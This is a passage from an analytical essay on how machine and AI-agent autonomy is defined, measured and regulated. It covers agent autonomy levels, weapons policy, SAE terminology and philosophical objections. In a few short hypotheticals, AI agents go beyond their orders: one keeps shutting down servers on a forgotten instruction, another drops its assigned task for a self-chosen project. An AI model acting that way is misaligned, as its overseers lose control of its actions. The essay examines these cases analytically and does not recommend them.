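| 4 | Approver | Works alone until something blocks it or needs sign-off | Supplies passwords and approves or rejects actions |
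| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues follow one request through all five levels, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. The level 3 agent draws up a plan, revises it when the user objects, and asks which parts of the literature to read more deeply. The level 4 agent shows the plan without inviting comment and interrupts the user only for things like a login or confirmation of the report's format. The level 5 agent delivers a finished report. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the points at which the agent has to involve the user change.

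From this they argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a program with access only to a calculator can have a lot if it runs all day in the background. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), instead relates levels of autonomy to how capable AI has become. It suggests that progress in capability makes the higher levels attainable, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes.

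Both positions are partly right. A developer can always limit a capable agent's autonomy, so capability does not force anyone to grant it. But there is rarely much point in removing the user from the work of an agent that fails without one. The practical advice still holds, because a company that releases an agent with nobody checking its work has chosen to do so and cannot attribute that choice to the model's improved capability.

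Under the work-system definition, even the level 5 agent is semi-autonomous, because a user asked for the report. Once the agent has started, the user can switch it off but cannot change the request. Schulte and colleagues reserve the work objective for people but do not require that people be able to revise it midway, so their definition puts this agent in the same category as one that checks in every hour. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" may be another AI agent, so an agent could be at level 1, with its user directing everything, even if no human were involved. Their levels describe how an agent depends on whatever gave it the task, not whether a person is in charge of the whole arrangement.

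### Measuring it

A benchmark for agents usually reports how many tasks the agent completes alone. If autonomy is separate from capability, this score does not measure autonomy, so Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen pass mark on all of them, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a standby user approves and rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would. If the agent still falls short, the user also gives advice, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes. A level 1 agent needs five rounds of testing, although an evaluator can save time by starting from a good guess of the agent's level.

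This procedure reintroduces capability as a factor in an agent's autonomy level. A skilled agent whose developer has made it wait for approval would stall in the first round, pass in the second and be rated level 4, which is correct. A second agent that is free to act alone but not good enough to finish without advice would be rated level 3. With a better model, it might rise to level 5 even if its developer's intentions for how it should treat the user had not changed. The test measures the least help an agent needs, whereas the definition concerns how much help its developers designed it to do without. Evaluators could distinguish these cases by logging whether the agent stopped because of a rule or because it was stuck.

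Other groups have built the separation into their measurements from the start. *OS-MAP* (2025) grades 416 everyday computer tasks by five levels of automation and, separately, by how widely the agent's skills must transfer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels of human intervention in research and recommends that developers report capability, reliability and risk separately. At level 3, a system chooses and runs its own experiments, but people have already defined the question.

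### Writing it into rules

Once autonomy is divided into levels, rules can refer to them. Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent, with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, to the outside body, which would also run its own private tests. A certificate would apply only to a particular set of tools and setting, so a developer who gave the agent access to a new database would have to renew it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, has already adopted the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

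The level of autonomy is a poor measure of danger when used alone. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that can earn money, one entirely by itself and the other only after a user clicks "approve". A safety framework based only on unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, even though the only difference is a single click.

Older industries have taken the same approach. SAE J3016 grades driving automation by levels, and ISO (2025) has published a standard vocabulary of levels for earth-moving machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery whose essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". bidt objects that under this wording a machine with a failed safety function would stop being autonomous, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. Still,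 a legal definition is of little use unless someone can check whether a machine meets it, and an inspector can check whether an operator has to be present.

### Who selects the target

The choice of definition has its most serious consequences for weapons. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system that can do this is autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous, even if its guidance is sophisticated.

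The Directive classifies a weapon by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the targets, rather than placing it on a scale. In terms of the stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the classification depends only on who or what chooses the action, however automated the other stages are.

A commander might send an uncrewed aircraft to patrol a valley and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. Under the Directive, the aircraft is an autonomous weapon because it selects the individual radars. Schulte and colleagues would call it semi-autonomous because the commander set the mission and each radar is only a means to it. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons under their definition would ban almost nothing armies want to buy, since armies have little use for a weapon that sets its own mission. Critics of these weapons worry about whether a person decides who or what gets hit, which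 the Directive's definition at least addresses.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less easy to enforce. Whether a weapon waits for an operator's choice may depend on a software setting, so the same aircraft could be semi-autonomous in the morning and autonomous in the afternoon without any visible change. Militaries also have a reason to change the setting, because an enemy can detect the radio signals used for remote control. Not everyone accepts the Pentagon's terms, either. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating them, amid disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

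Governments have been discussing international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pressed unsuccessfully for a binding treaty to be negotiated within a year. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, emphasises Russia's opposition.

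After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference adopted a weaker mandate for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Because the mandate requires consensus, any state that dislikes how a draft distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons can block it.

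## The view that no machine should be called autonomous

The Munich group reserves "autonomous" for a machine that hardly anyone wants to build, whereas most engineers use the word for machines they already make. Some researchers would rather not apply it to machines at all. Stensson and Jansson (2014), in the journal *Ergonomics*, argue from moral philosophy that technology cannot be autonomous. Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, American researchers who study how people and machines work together, argue that autonomy is always relative to a particular task and situation.

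### The right to be wrong

Stensson and Jansson start from Immanuel Kant's contrast between autonomy and heteronomy. Kant defined autonomy of the will, in the translation that Chiodo (2022) quotes, as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". A heteronomous will takes its law from somewhere else, such as a ruler or a hope of reward. For Kant, autonomous people follow a moral law rather than doing as they please. This law, the categorical imperative, commands an action regardless of any further purpose. Most practical rules are conditional. For example, "Save fuel if you want to reach Hamburg" binds only someone who wants to reach Hamburg. An autopilot follows only conditional rules, and people supply the purpose.

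Stensson and Jansson argue that no machine, however advanced, should be called autonomous. In their account, an autonomous being is beyond external control and has the right to be wrong, a right justified by accountability and an insightful understanding of real-life values. They hold that technology cannot have these qualities.

A diverted flight shows what a right to be wrong might involve. Suppose a captain diverts to Bremen because of a fuel reading that later proves faulty. The decision was mistaken, but the captain had the authority to make it, can explain it to the airline and can accept blame for it. If flight-planning software orders the same diversion, engineers find and correct the fault without asking whether the software had a right to make the decision.

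The condition about external control is harder to apply, even to people. A captain obeys regulations, company orders and air traffic control. Stensson and Jansson presumably mean that others can command, persuade or punish the captain, who still decides whether to comply, whereas an engineer can rewrite a machine's software.

"Autonomous" is now used for technology that manages itself more intelligently than ordinary automation, and Stensson and Jansson call this use "maladaptive". In their model, six sources of confusion reinforce one another in a vicious circle and lead to two problems that reduce human authority. For example, a manufacturer might call a control-room system autonomous, and the operators might take this to mean that it understands the situation and question it less. Managers might then leave the operators fewer decisions, which would make the name seem more accurate. After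 an accident, nobody would be sure who should have decided. To prevent this, Stensson and Jansson want designers to spell out the different roles of people and machines, and who is responsible for what.

The argument is weakest on how much of this the word itself causes. Stensson and Jansson mention the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the crew lost control of the airliner after its autopilot disconnected, as a wake-up call about automation and simulator training. But the autopilot was conventional automation, which pilots do not usually call autonomous, so people can lose control of a machine whatever it is called. To isolate the effect of the word, an experimenter could give two groups of operators the same system, call it "autonomous" for one group and "automated" for the other, and compare how soon they intervened.

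A related argument about rights supports their philosophical premise that machines cannot be accountable. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that nobody should grant an entity freedom of action unless it can recognise the same right in others and is liable to blame or punishment for violating it. They conclude that machines fail this condition and that responsibility rests with the people who use them. In Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic argues instead that AI systems must themselves bear part of the accountability.

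Whether a machine can be accountable depends on what accountability requires. Some machines already qualify if a system only has to record its decisions and give reasons for them. The case for machines is far weaker if a system has to understand that it deserved blame and change its conduct for that reason. Stensson and Jansson need this stronger meaning, because they base the right to be wrong on an understanding of values as well as on accountability.

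### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) start from ordinary usage instead of Kant and find two senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country.

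A machine can have a lot of ability to act by itself but little freedom to do so, or the reverse. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than they were allowed to. A failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A machine with little ability and little freedom is a burden on its operators. One with a lot of both can still be difficult to work with if people cannot tell what it is doing or what it will do next.

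A machine can be autonomous in one of these senses and not in the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, consider a computer at about level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it. Its place on the scale suggests that it is semi-autonomous. But it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do all the task work, and has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it works entirely at the human's direction and initiative.

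Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues use the example of the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The cars had to find their way over a set course without help. A car that could do this was fully autonomous on the course, but might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so one might call them semi-autonomous. If the organisers had asked only for driving on an empty road, the same cars would have been fully autonomous. Johnson and colleagues conclude that almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, and that autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation.

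Bradshaw and colleagues call the term "autonomous system" a misnomer because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation. Even a thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed at its one job, but it would not be if it were installed outdoors in Antarctica. At the other extreme, a US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on the rest of the team, which depends on the wider mission and on other units nearby.

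This reasoning supports only a weaker conclusion, that engineers should specify the task and conditions when they call a machine autonomous. People can use a relative term safely if they know what it is relative to. A watch that keeps water out at fifty metres can be called waterproof even though it would leak at five hundred. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves still write about "autonomous capabilities", and their closing paragraphs refer to "autonomous systems" without quotation marks.

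Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that deployed machines depend on people. Military uncrewed aircraft, NASA rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster-inspection robots have all needed human experts in crucial roles. In their view, the machines' limitations are not the only reason, because joint work with people was, or should have been, part of the mission plan. They accept that minimising human involvement can make sense, for example in some manufacturing jobs. NASA also designed the Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft without people in the loop, because radio signals would take too long to arrive in an emergency.

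In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the brightest machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future, a forecast that looks doubtful now that general-purpose language models exist. Their point about responsibility has held up better. They observe that only people are held responsible for the consequences of a machine's actions, and only people decide how much authority to give it. Stensson and Jansson would agree, but they derive this from what autonomy is, while Bradshaw and colleagues present it as a fact about how people and machines work together.

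### The Pentagon's advisers

Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force had to identify new military uses for autonomy, anticipate vulnerabilities and recommend ways to overcome the obstacles to using it. It reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Department of Defense had paid for, and recommended that the department abandon the levels.

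The task force objected that the levels draw attention to the computer rather than to its collaboration with the operator. They also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. An uncrewed aircraft might hold its course unaided while software and an analyst study its pictures together and a commander decides where to send it next. The aircraft would then be at several levels at once, and the division of work could change again before landing. The task force proposed that designers instead ask which decisions to give to people and which to computers at each rank of command, how this division should change during the mission, and what the design sacrifices. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may adapt badly to a surprise.

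The task force was equally impatient with attempts to define autonomy, which it called "a waste of both time and money". It told commanders that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is, and that humans supervise every system to some degree. Bradshaw and colleagues quote this approvingly in *Seven Deadly Myths*. The two documents are not independent, however, since the board's report cites earlier work by David Woods, who co-wrote the article.

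Despite these complaints, the Defense Science Board kept the word. It defined autonomy as a capability that makes a system's action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Under this definition, which is very different from Kant's, any capability that people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous.

The board also thought that the word made some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, and that this fear kept them from adopting useful machines. Stensson and Jansson have nearly the opposite worry, that the word leads people to surrender authority to machines. Both effects are possible, perhaps in different people, but the results of a campaign against the word could depend greatly on which is more common.

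### Why car engineers avoid the word

The best-known official advice against the word "autonomous" concerns cars. SAE International (2021), the engineering society that grades driving automation by levels, lists the word among the "deprecated terms" in the April 2021 edition of its standard J3016. The society prefers "driving automation", because automation means using devices to replace human labour, and the labour here is driving.

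SAE International gives several reasons for avoiding the word "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it later became a synonym for "automated". Some people now apply it only to level 5 driving automation, where a car can drive itself anywhere a typically skilled human can, while others apply it to every level. Under some US state laws, it applies from about level 3, where the car does all the driving but may prompt a person to take over.

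The word "autonomous" also obscures whether a car depends on outside help. If a car needs data from other vehicles or from a control centre for important functions, SAE International would call it cooperative instead of autonomous. In law, autonomy means the capacity for self-governance, but even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and "obey the commands of users".

The legal reason rules out calling any driving system autonomous. But the point about outside help implies that a car could be autonomous if it performed all its functions by itself, and SAE International concedes that some systems "may indeed be autonomous" in that sense. SAE International is therefore recommending clear language for one industry, not claiming that autonomous machines are impossible.

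SAE International's definition of the driving task also leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel, which it treats as the user's. In a fleet of driverless taxis, software might choose even the destinations, but a dispatcher would still have defined the purposes it served, so the Munich group would call such a taxi semi-autonomous.

According to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, engineers have treated the term "autonomous" as inappropriate since the first edition of J3016 in 2014. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent document from ISO and SAE, also deprecates the term. ISO has marked that document for revision, but the 2021 wording still appears to be the latest.

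### The case for keeping the word

The advice seems to have had little effect, judging by the magazine's own title. The Pentagon also kept using the word. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeated the Defense Science Board's definition to an audience from the arms industry. Zenko reports in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* that the board called its next study of the subject *Autonomy*.

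Defenders of the word can argue that engineers are free to give it a technical meaning, as physicists did with "work". Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, distinguish a descriptive use of "autonomy" for technology from a normative use for humans. An engineer who calls a robot autonomous in the descriptive sense is describing how it operates, not granting it rights. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Responsibility*, adopt the engineering term even though they expect it to irritate philosophers. Like Müller and colleagues, they use it for systems that can achieve certain goals by themselves under uncertainty, and keep "automation" for predefined tasks. Engineers who gave up "autonomous" would need another word to make that distinction.

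Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, points out that anyone who cites Kant to correct how engineers use "autonomy" could in turn be corrected by citing an older use, such as political autonomy in Herodotus. Gransche wants to keep the meanings separate so that people do not draw conclusions about one kind of autonomy from facts about another.

This reply answers Stensson and Jansson's claim about what "autonomous" must mean, but it only partly answers their worry about the word's effects. A definition helps only people who have read it, so the word is easier to defend in a specification that defines it than in an advertisement. Kim and colleagues found that many robotics researchers leave their definitions unstated. Drivers are less likely than researchers to look one up. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* argues that confusion between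 "automated" and "autonomous" cars has already raised expectations of current technology and led the public and governments to make poor predictions.

### Agreement and disagreement with the Munich group

Schulte, Meitinger and Onken agree with Stensson and Jansson that a truly autonomous machine would be outside human control, but the two groups disagree about whether such a machine is possible. Schulte and his colleagues gave ethical and practical reasons against building one, which they would not need if it were impossible to build. Stensson and Jansson would reply that even an agent that had taken over everything a pilot does could not answer for its choices or understand the values at stake.

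Suppose an uncrewed aircraft lands after a mission and then, without orders, takes off again to survey an oil spill. Under the 2009 definition, it would be autonomous if it had fully replaced its human operators and the new objective was really its own. Stensson and Jansson would see a machine out of control, for which people were still responsible. Bradshaw and colleagues would ask how well it could survey a spill and what help it would need. They would not call either the aircraft or a human pilot autonomous without qualification, whereas the other two groups take people as their model of autonomy.

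The Munich group's 2016 revision, which defines autonomy as authorisation to set the objective, comes closer to Stensson and Jansson's idea of a right to be wrong. Under this definition, people could in principle authorise a machine, although the Munich group recommends that they don't. Stensson and Jansson would not consider authorisation enough, because they think this right depends on qualities a machine cannot have.

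They would presumably reject "semi-autonomous" too, since it implies that a machine can have some autonomy, and in their view it can have none. Johnson and colleagues object instead that we learn from the term only that a machine could not do everything on its own. The Munich group uses the term for a machine that needs only to be given a mission, but an operator who knew only the everyday meaning would expect to have to help it.

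## Is setting one's own objective a difference in kind?

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), comes close to the Munich group's definition. It defines a system as autonomous if it can change its goal or its "intended domain of use" without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under any of these constraints is heteronomous. One that runs without human intervention under specified conditions is merely automated, so a driverless car that needs no help but goes where its passengers send it would be automated and heteronomous.

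The ISO/IEC definition is easier to meet than the Munich definition in one respect. If a parcel-sorting machine started handling luggage on its own initiative and without oversight, it would have modified its domain of use, so ISO/IEC would call it autonomous. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken would still call it semi-autonomous as long as it was sorting things for its owner.

The standard also defines an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Taken literally, this means an AI system that replaced its goal with one of its own would stop being an AI system when it became autonomous. The two definitions are more consistent if people supply the first objective and the system may later change it. The OECD removed "human-defined" from its own definition of an AI system in 2023. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, a system's objectives can still always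 be traced back to the human who began its development. But some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems, and when a model learns from data, its engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the data.

ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy contradicts definitions in which the system's goals are predetermined, such as ALFUS's and acatech's. bidt asks how far a goal could be the system's "own" and how such a goal would relate to people's reasons for building the system. Standards bodies have not agreed on an answer. ISO, which co-publishes the AI standard, defines autonomy in its draft robotics vocabulary as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention, and allows for degrees of autonomy. BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy in aviation as a scale of human oversight and control.

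### Independence and objectives

The dispute would be easier to settle if setting one's own objective were only the last step in becoming independent. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of this kind, which Zeigler proposed in 1990 for intelligent control systems. A system at level 1 achieves objectives that somebody has set, one at level 2 can adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 can develop its own objectives.

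Other scales stop before the point where a system sets its own objective. *Defining AI Agents* describes one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the SAE levels for cars. At its highest level, an AI system can perform all tasks without oversight or control, but the scale does not cover who chooses the tasks.

Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, define the levels mathematically. They write u(t) for the user's input at time t. A system is non-autonomous if it needs input at every moment, and fully autonomous if u(t) is empty at every moment. For systems that need input from time to time, they calculate a ratio:

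α = moments without user input / all moments observed

The closer α is to 1, the more autonomous the system. Yet Kugele and colleagues let a human give a fully autonomous system its initial goal. For such a system, the input u(t) in their formula is empty from the start, so the goal has to reach it by a route the formula leaves out.

*Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, also treats the goal as external to the robot, as part of the task. It defines a task by its possible states, initial states, goal states, a rule for how the world changes, and a deadline, and describes a robot separately by its hardware and algorithm. A robot's "fulfilment" is the share of its possible courses of behaviour that reach a goal state in time, and it measures how little help the robot needs with the task. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool scores a perfect 1, given enough time and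 a strong enough air conditioner.

In both schemes, a machine could become perfectly independent without being able to set its own goal. This is good evidence that setting an objective is not just a high degree of independence. The Munich criterion still may not mark a sharp line, because the ability to set objectives might itself come in degrees. *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (2018) treats goal management as one of five aspects of autonomy, and designers can replace human intervention in one aspect while keeping it in another.

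### Goals that come from motivations

Two computer scientists, Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, did argue for a sharp line. They proposed a hierarchy in which each class is a subset of the one before:

- An object is anything with attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's.
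- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals.

A coffee cup becomes an agent when someone uses it to hold coffee, because it then serves that person's goal. It becomes an object again when nobody is using it. Unlike goals, motivations do not describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may generate the goal of robbing a bank.

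Luck and d'Inverno argue that some agents must generate their own goals from motivations, because if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. They conclude that autonomy is absolute: "It either exists or it does not."

Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally gives itself the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may switch to the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it can decide to pause. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it. But they define its achievement as fitting tyres on a production line, so an engineer has already decided what the robot is for. The Munich group would therefore call it semi-autonomous.

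Luck and d'Inverno could answer that people did not choose their own hunger or curiosity either. That is fair, so the origin of a motivation cannot by itself separate people from robots. A more useful difference is how many purposes a motivation can support. Curiosity may lead someone to astronomy or gossip, whereas a motivation to fit tyres leads to one kind of work. Many possible motivations lie between these extremes.

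A later chapter by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, explains how an agent might get from motivations to goals. Each motivation has a kind, a strength, and a marker for whether the strength can vary. Hunger, for example, grows the longer the agent goes without food. The agent searches a repository of known goals and selects those that would do most to satisfy its motivations. Generating a goal in this model therefore means choosing from existing ones, much as the Munich group's aircraft activate goals that a developer wrote beforehand. Luck and colleagues still treat goal generation as an all-or-nothing ability, but they admit to "ignoring possibilities of degrees of goal generation".

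### Sub-goals and the boundary of the work system

Any machine that plans has to set some goals for itself. Suppose a manager tells a software agent to keep a warehouse stocked. A supplier is late, so the agent sets itself the goal of finding another and tells a second agent to compare prices. The same agents can be classified in two ways, depending on where an observer draws the boundary of the work system. If the system contains only the two agents, the first agent is its operating force and has defined the objective. If the system also includes the manager, both agents are supporting means and finding a supplier is a sub-task.

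In 2016, Schulte's group told designers to take great care over the work objective because it determines the system's boundary. This advice and the rule against nested work systems make diagrams consistent, but two designers could follow both and still draw different boundaries.

The Munich group could better defend its distinction by asking what the agent would do if the order were withdrawn. If the manager closes the warehouse and the agent stops looking for suppliers, then finding one was only a means to the manager's end, wherever anyone draws the boundary. If the agent has been told about the closure and keeps buying stock, it may have acquired an objective of its own, though the tester would first have to rule out a fault such as a badly written program. The Munich group's aircraft would count as semi-autonomous under this test, because they drop their commitments when a mission is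 accomplished or becomes unachievable.

This test works less well for vague orders. A manager might tell the agent to do whatever is good for the company. The agent would stop when told to, so all its goals would count as sub-goals, but it would have supplied nearly all of their content. Orders therefore vary in how much of an objective they specify, even if whether the objective depends on an order is a yes-or-no question.

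### Crews that follow orders

An airline decides where its crew flies, so the 2009 definition can count the crew as autonomous only if being able to set an objective is enough, even if the crew doesn't do so. Luck and colleagues support this by arguing that an autonomous agent can adopt somebody else's goal without losing its autonomy, because it does so voluntarily and for its own reasons. For example, Steve can refuse if Michael asks him to help write a paper, whereas the cup on Steve's desk has no choice about holding tea.

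The Munich group's aircraft refuse missions when they lack resources, so a machine's ability to refuse is not enough to show that it sets its own objectives. A pilot's refusal is different because it can come from the pilot's other interests. A pilot might turn down a flight that seemed pointless, or give up flying to become a gardener.

Most of the evidence that pilots can set their own objectives comes from outside the cockpit. Pilots resign, go on strike and start their own airlines, but an observer who watched only a routine flight would see none of this. A machine built for one task does nothing outside that task. To get comparable evidence, an engineer would have to leave the machine without orders and see whether it took up a project, which few operators have a reason to try.

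### Ability, permission and use

The crew shows that having an ability differs from using it, and that permission can differ from both. A machine has the ability to set its own objective if it can form one that does not derive from its orders. It has permission if someone with authority over the work allows it to do so, and it uses the ability when it acts on such an objective.

Suppose a machine has completely replaced its operators and could set its own objectives, but its owners have forbidden it to. The machine is autonomous under the 2009 definition, if that definition is about ability, but not under the 2016 definition, which is about authorisation. Now suppose a company authorises a planning program to decide what the company should aim for, but the program can only repeat last year's plan. The program would have the authorisation that the 2016 definition requires, if people could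 give it to a machine, but not the ability that the 2009 definition requires. The contrast is not perfectly clear, because the 2009 paper also mentions full authority, which a strict reader might take to include permission.

The same split appears in the wider literature. Goodrich and colleagues report that some researchers define autonomy by an agent's capabilities, while others regard it as "a social notion", a relationship between the agent and somebody else. They point out that Sheridan's levels presuppose a machine's capability and specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting its work. Adewumi and colleagues combine the two views by defining fully autonomous AI as AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight, so a machine with the same ability under supervision would not qualify.

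Defenders of the work-system view could accept that ability and permission are separate properties and use whichever suits the job. A designer dividing authority between people and machines needs to specify what each machine is permitted to do, while someone investigating why a machine did something nobody ordered needs to know what it was able to do. Using both properties would make the view more useful, but its defenders would have to give up the idea that a single criterion separates autonomous machines from the rest.

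### Could a machine's goal become its own?

Adewumi and colleagues cite the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig to support the possibility of machines that set their own objectives. Totschnig argued in 2020 that an AI could in principle come to determine its own goals, not that anyone could build such an AI at the time.

Many writers on advanced AI had argued the opposite. In their view, a rational agent has a final goal, which all its other goals serve, and judges every action by it. Abandoning the final goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent would always judge the change to be a mistake. No higher goal could justify the change either, because the final goal is by definition the highest.

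Totschnig replies that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. An AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible would eventually have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paper clip when no paper is left to clip. Totschnig argues that specifying the alloy, shape and size would not solve the problem, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given an order today that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to guess what the author would have wanted. As an AI learns, its interpretation of its goal may change so much that it has in practice set its own.

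Totschnig also argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only because the goal serves some value, and it would drop a goal if it could find no such value.

The argument about interpretation is more convincing than the argument about values, but it supports only a difference in degree. An agent can reinterpret its orders slightly or drastically, and there is no obvious point at which the goal stops being the one it was given. The argument about values would support a difference in kind, because the agent would reject its goal instead of reinterpreting it. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but that seems too strong, because it works only if an AI that understood values would also be moved by them. People can learn the rules of a religion without following them, and an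 AI might likewise understand why its goal was worthless and keep pursuing it.

### Five cases

Ability and permission can differ, so the table shows them separately for five systems. The objective here is whatever each system is currently trying to achieve.

| System | Who set the objective | Who can change it | Who is permitted to | Under the 2009 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding an altitude | The crew | The crew | The crew, subject to air traffic control | Conventional automation |
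| Airline crew flying to Hamburg | The airline | The airline and the crew | The airline, and the captain in an emergency | Autonomous |
| Robotaxi with a destination | The passenger | The passenger and the taxi company | The passenger, within the company's limits | Semi-autonomous |
| AI agent with a standing instruction | The user | The user, and partly the agent, by reinterpreting it | The user | Semi-autonomous |
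| AI agent told to choose its own research question | The user set the aim and the agent chose the question | The user, and the agent for the question | The user, and the agent for the question | Semi-autonomous, but a borderline case |

Under the 2016 definition, the crew of a scheduled airline flight would not be autonomous, even though the crew was supposed to be the model of autonomy. In the Munich group's own example, the airline's dispatchers supply the objective for the flight, so the crew is not authorised to define it.

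The disagreement over whether a robotaxi is autonomous is about words. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels of autonomy. At the highest, an application acts "fully autonomously under all conditions", and people decide only whether to use it and perhaps how to set it up. The guideline's example of setup is entering an autonomous vehicle's destination address. Kugele and colleagues also count cars at SAE levels 4 and 5 as fully autonomous. The Munich group would agree that the car drives itself but still call it semi-autonomous, because a passenger chose the destination.

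Under current usage, both AI agents would also be highly autonomous if their users left them alone. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, follows the OECD's 2026 account of autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. On that account, it doesn't matter that the first agent is carrying out an order while the second has chosen part of its own work.

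A standing instruction can outlast the person who gave it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to keep the company's computing costs low and then leaves. Nobody else remembers the instruction, but the agent goes on switching off servers. It did not set its own objective, so it is not autonomous in the Munich sense. But a semi-autonomous machine is supposed to get its tasks from a human-led operating force, and this agent no longer has one. The 2009 definition has no category for it. The questions in the table still have answers: the former manager set the objective, an administrator could change it, and the company has not decided who is allowed to.

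The agent that chooses its own research question is harder to classify. It goes a step further than a level 3 system in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), whose question people have already defined. The question is still a sub-goal if the agent would drop it when the user ended the project. But a doctoral student told by a supervisor to choose a topic has much the same permission, and most people would say the student had set an objective.

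The student could also decide that the doctorate was not worth finishing and open a bakery. Suppose a user asked the agent for a research question in battery chemistry, and the agent concluded that the field needed no more research. If it reported this and waited for instructions, it would still be semi-autonomous. If it started another project for reasons that did not derive from the user's request, and no human was left in the operating force, it would be autonomous by the 2009 definition, whether or not it had permission.

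## Should a machine be allowed to set its own objective?

Schulte, Meitinger and Onken thought that engineers could in theory build an artificial autonomous system, but gave two reasons not to. The ethical reason is that such a machine could assign itself an objective with unforeseeable or even harmful consequences for people. The pragmatic reason is that people do not need a machine outside human authority, because it would no longer serve them in their work. They spent only a sentence or two on each reason and left most of the premises unstated.

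### Harm from self-chosen objectives

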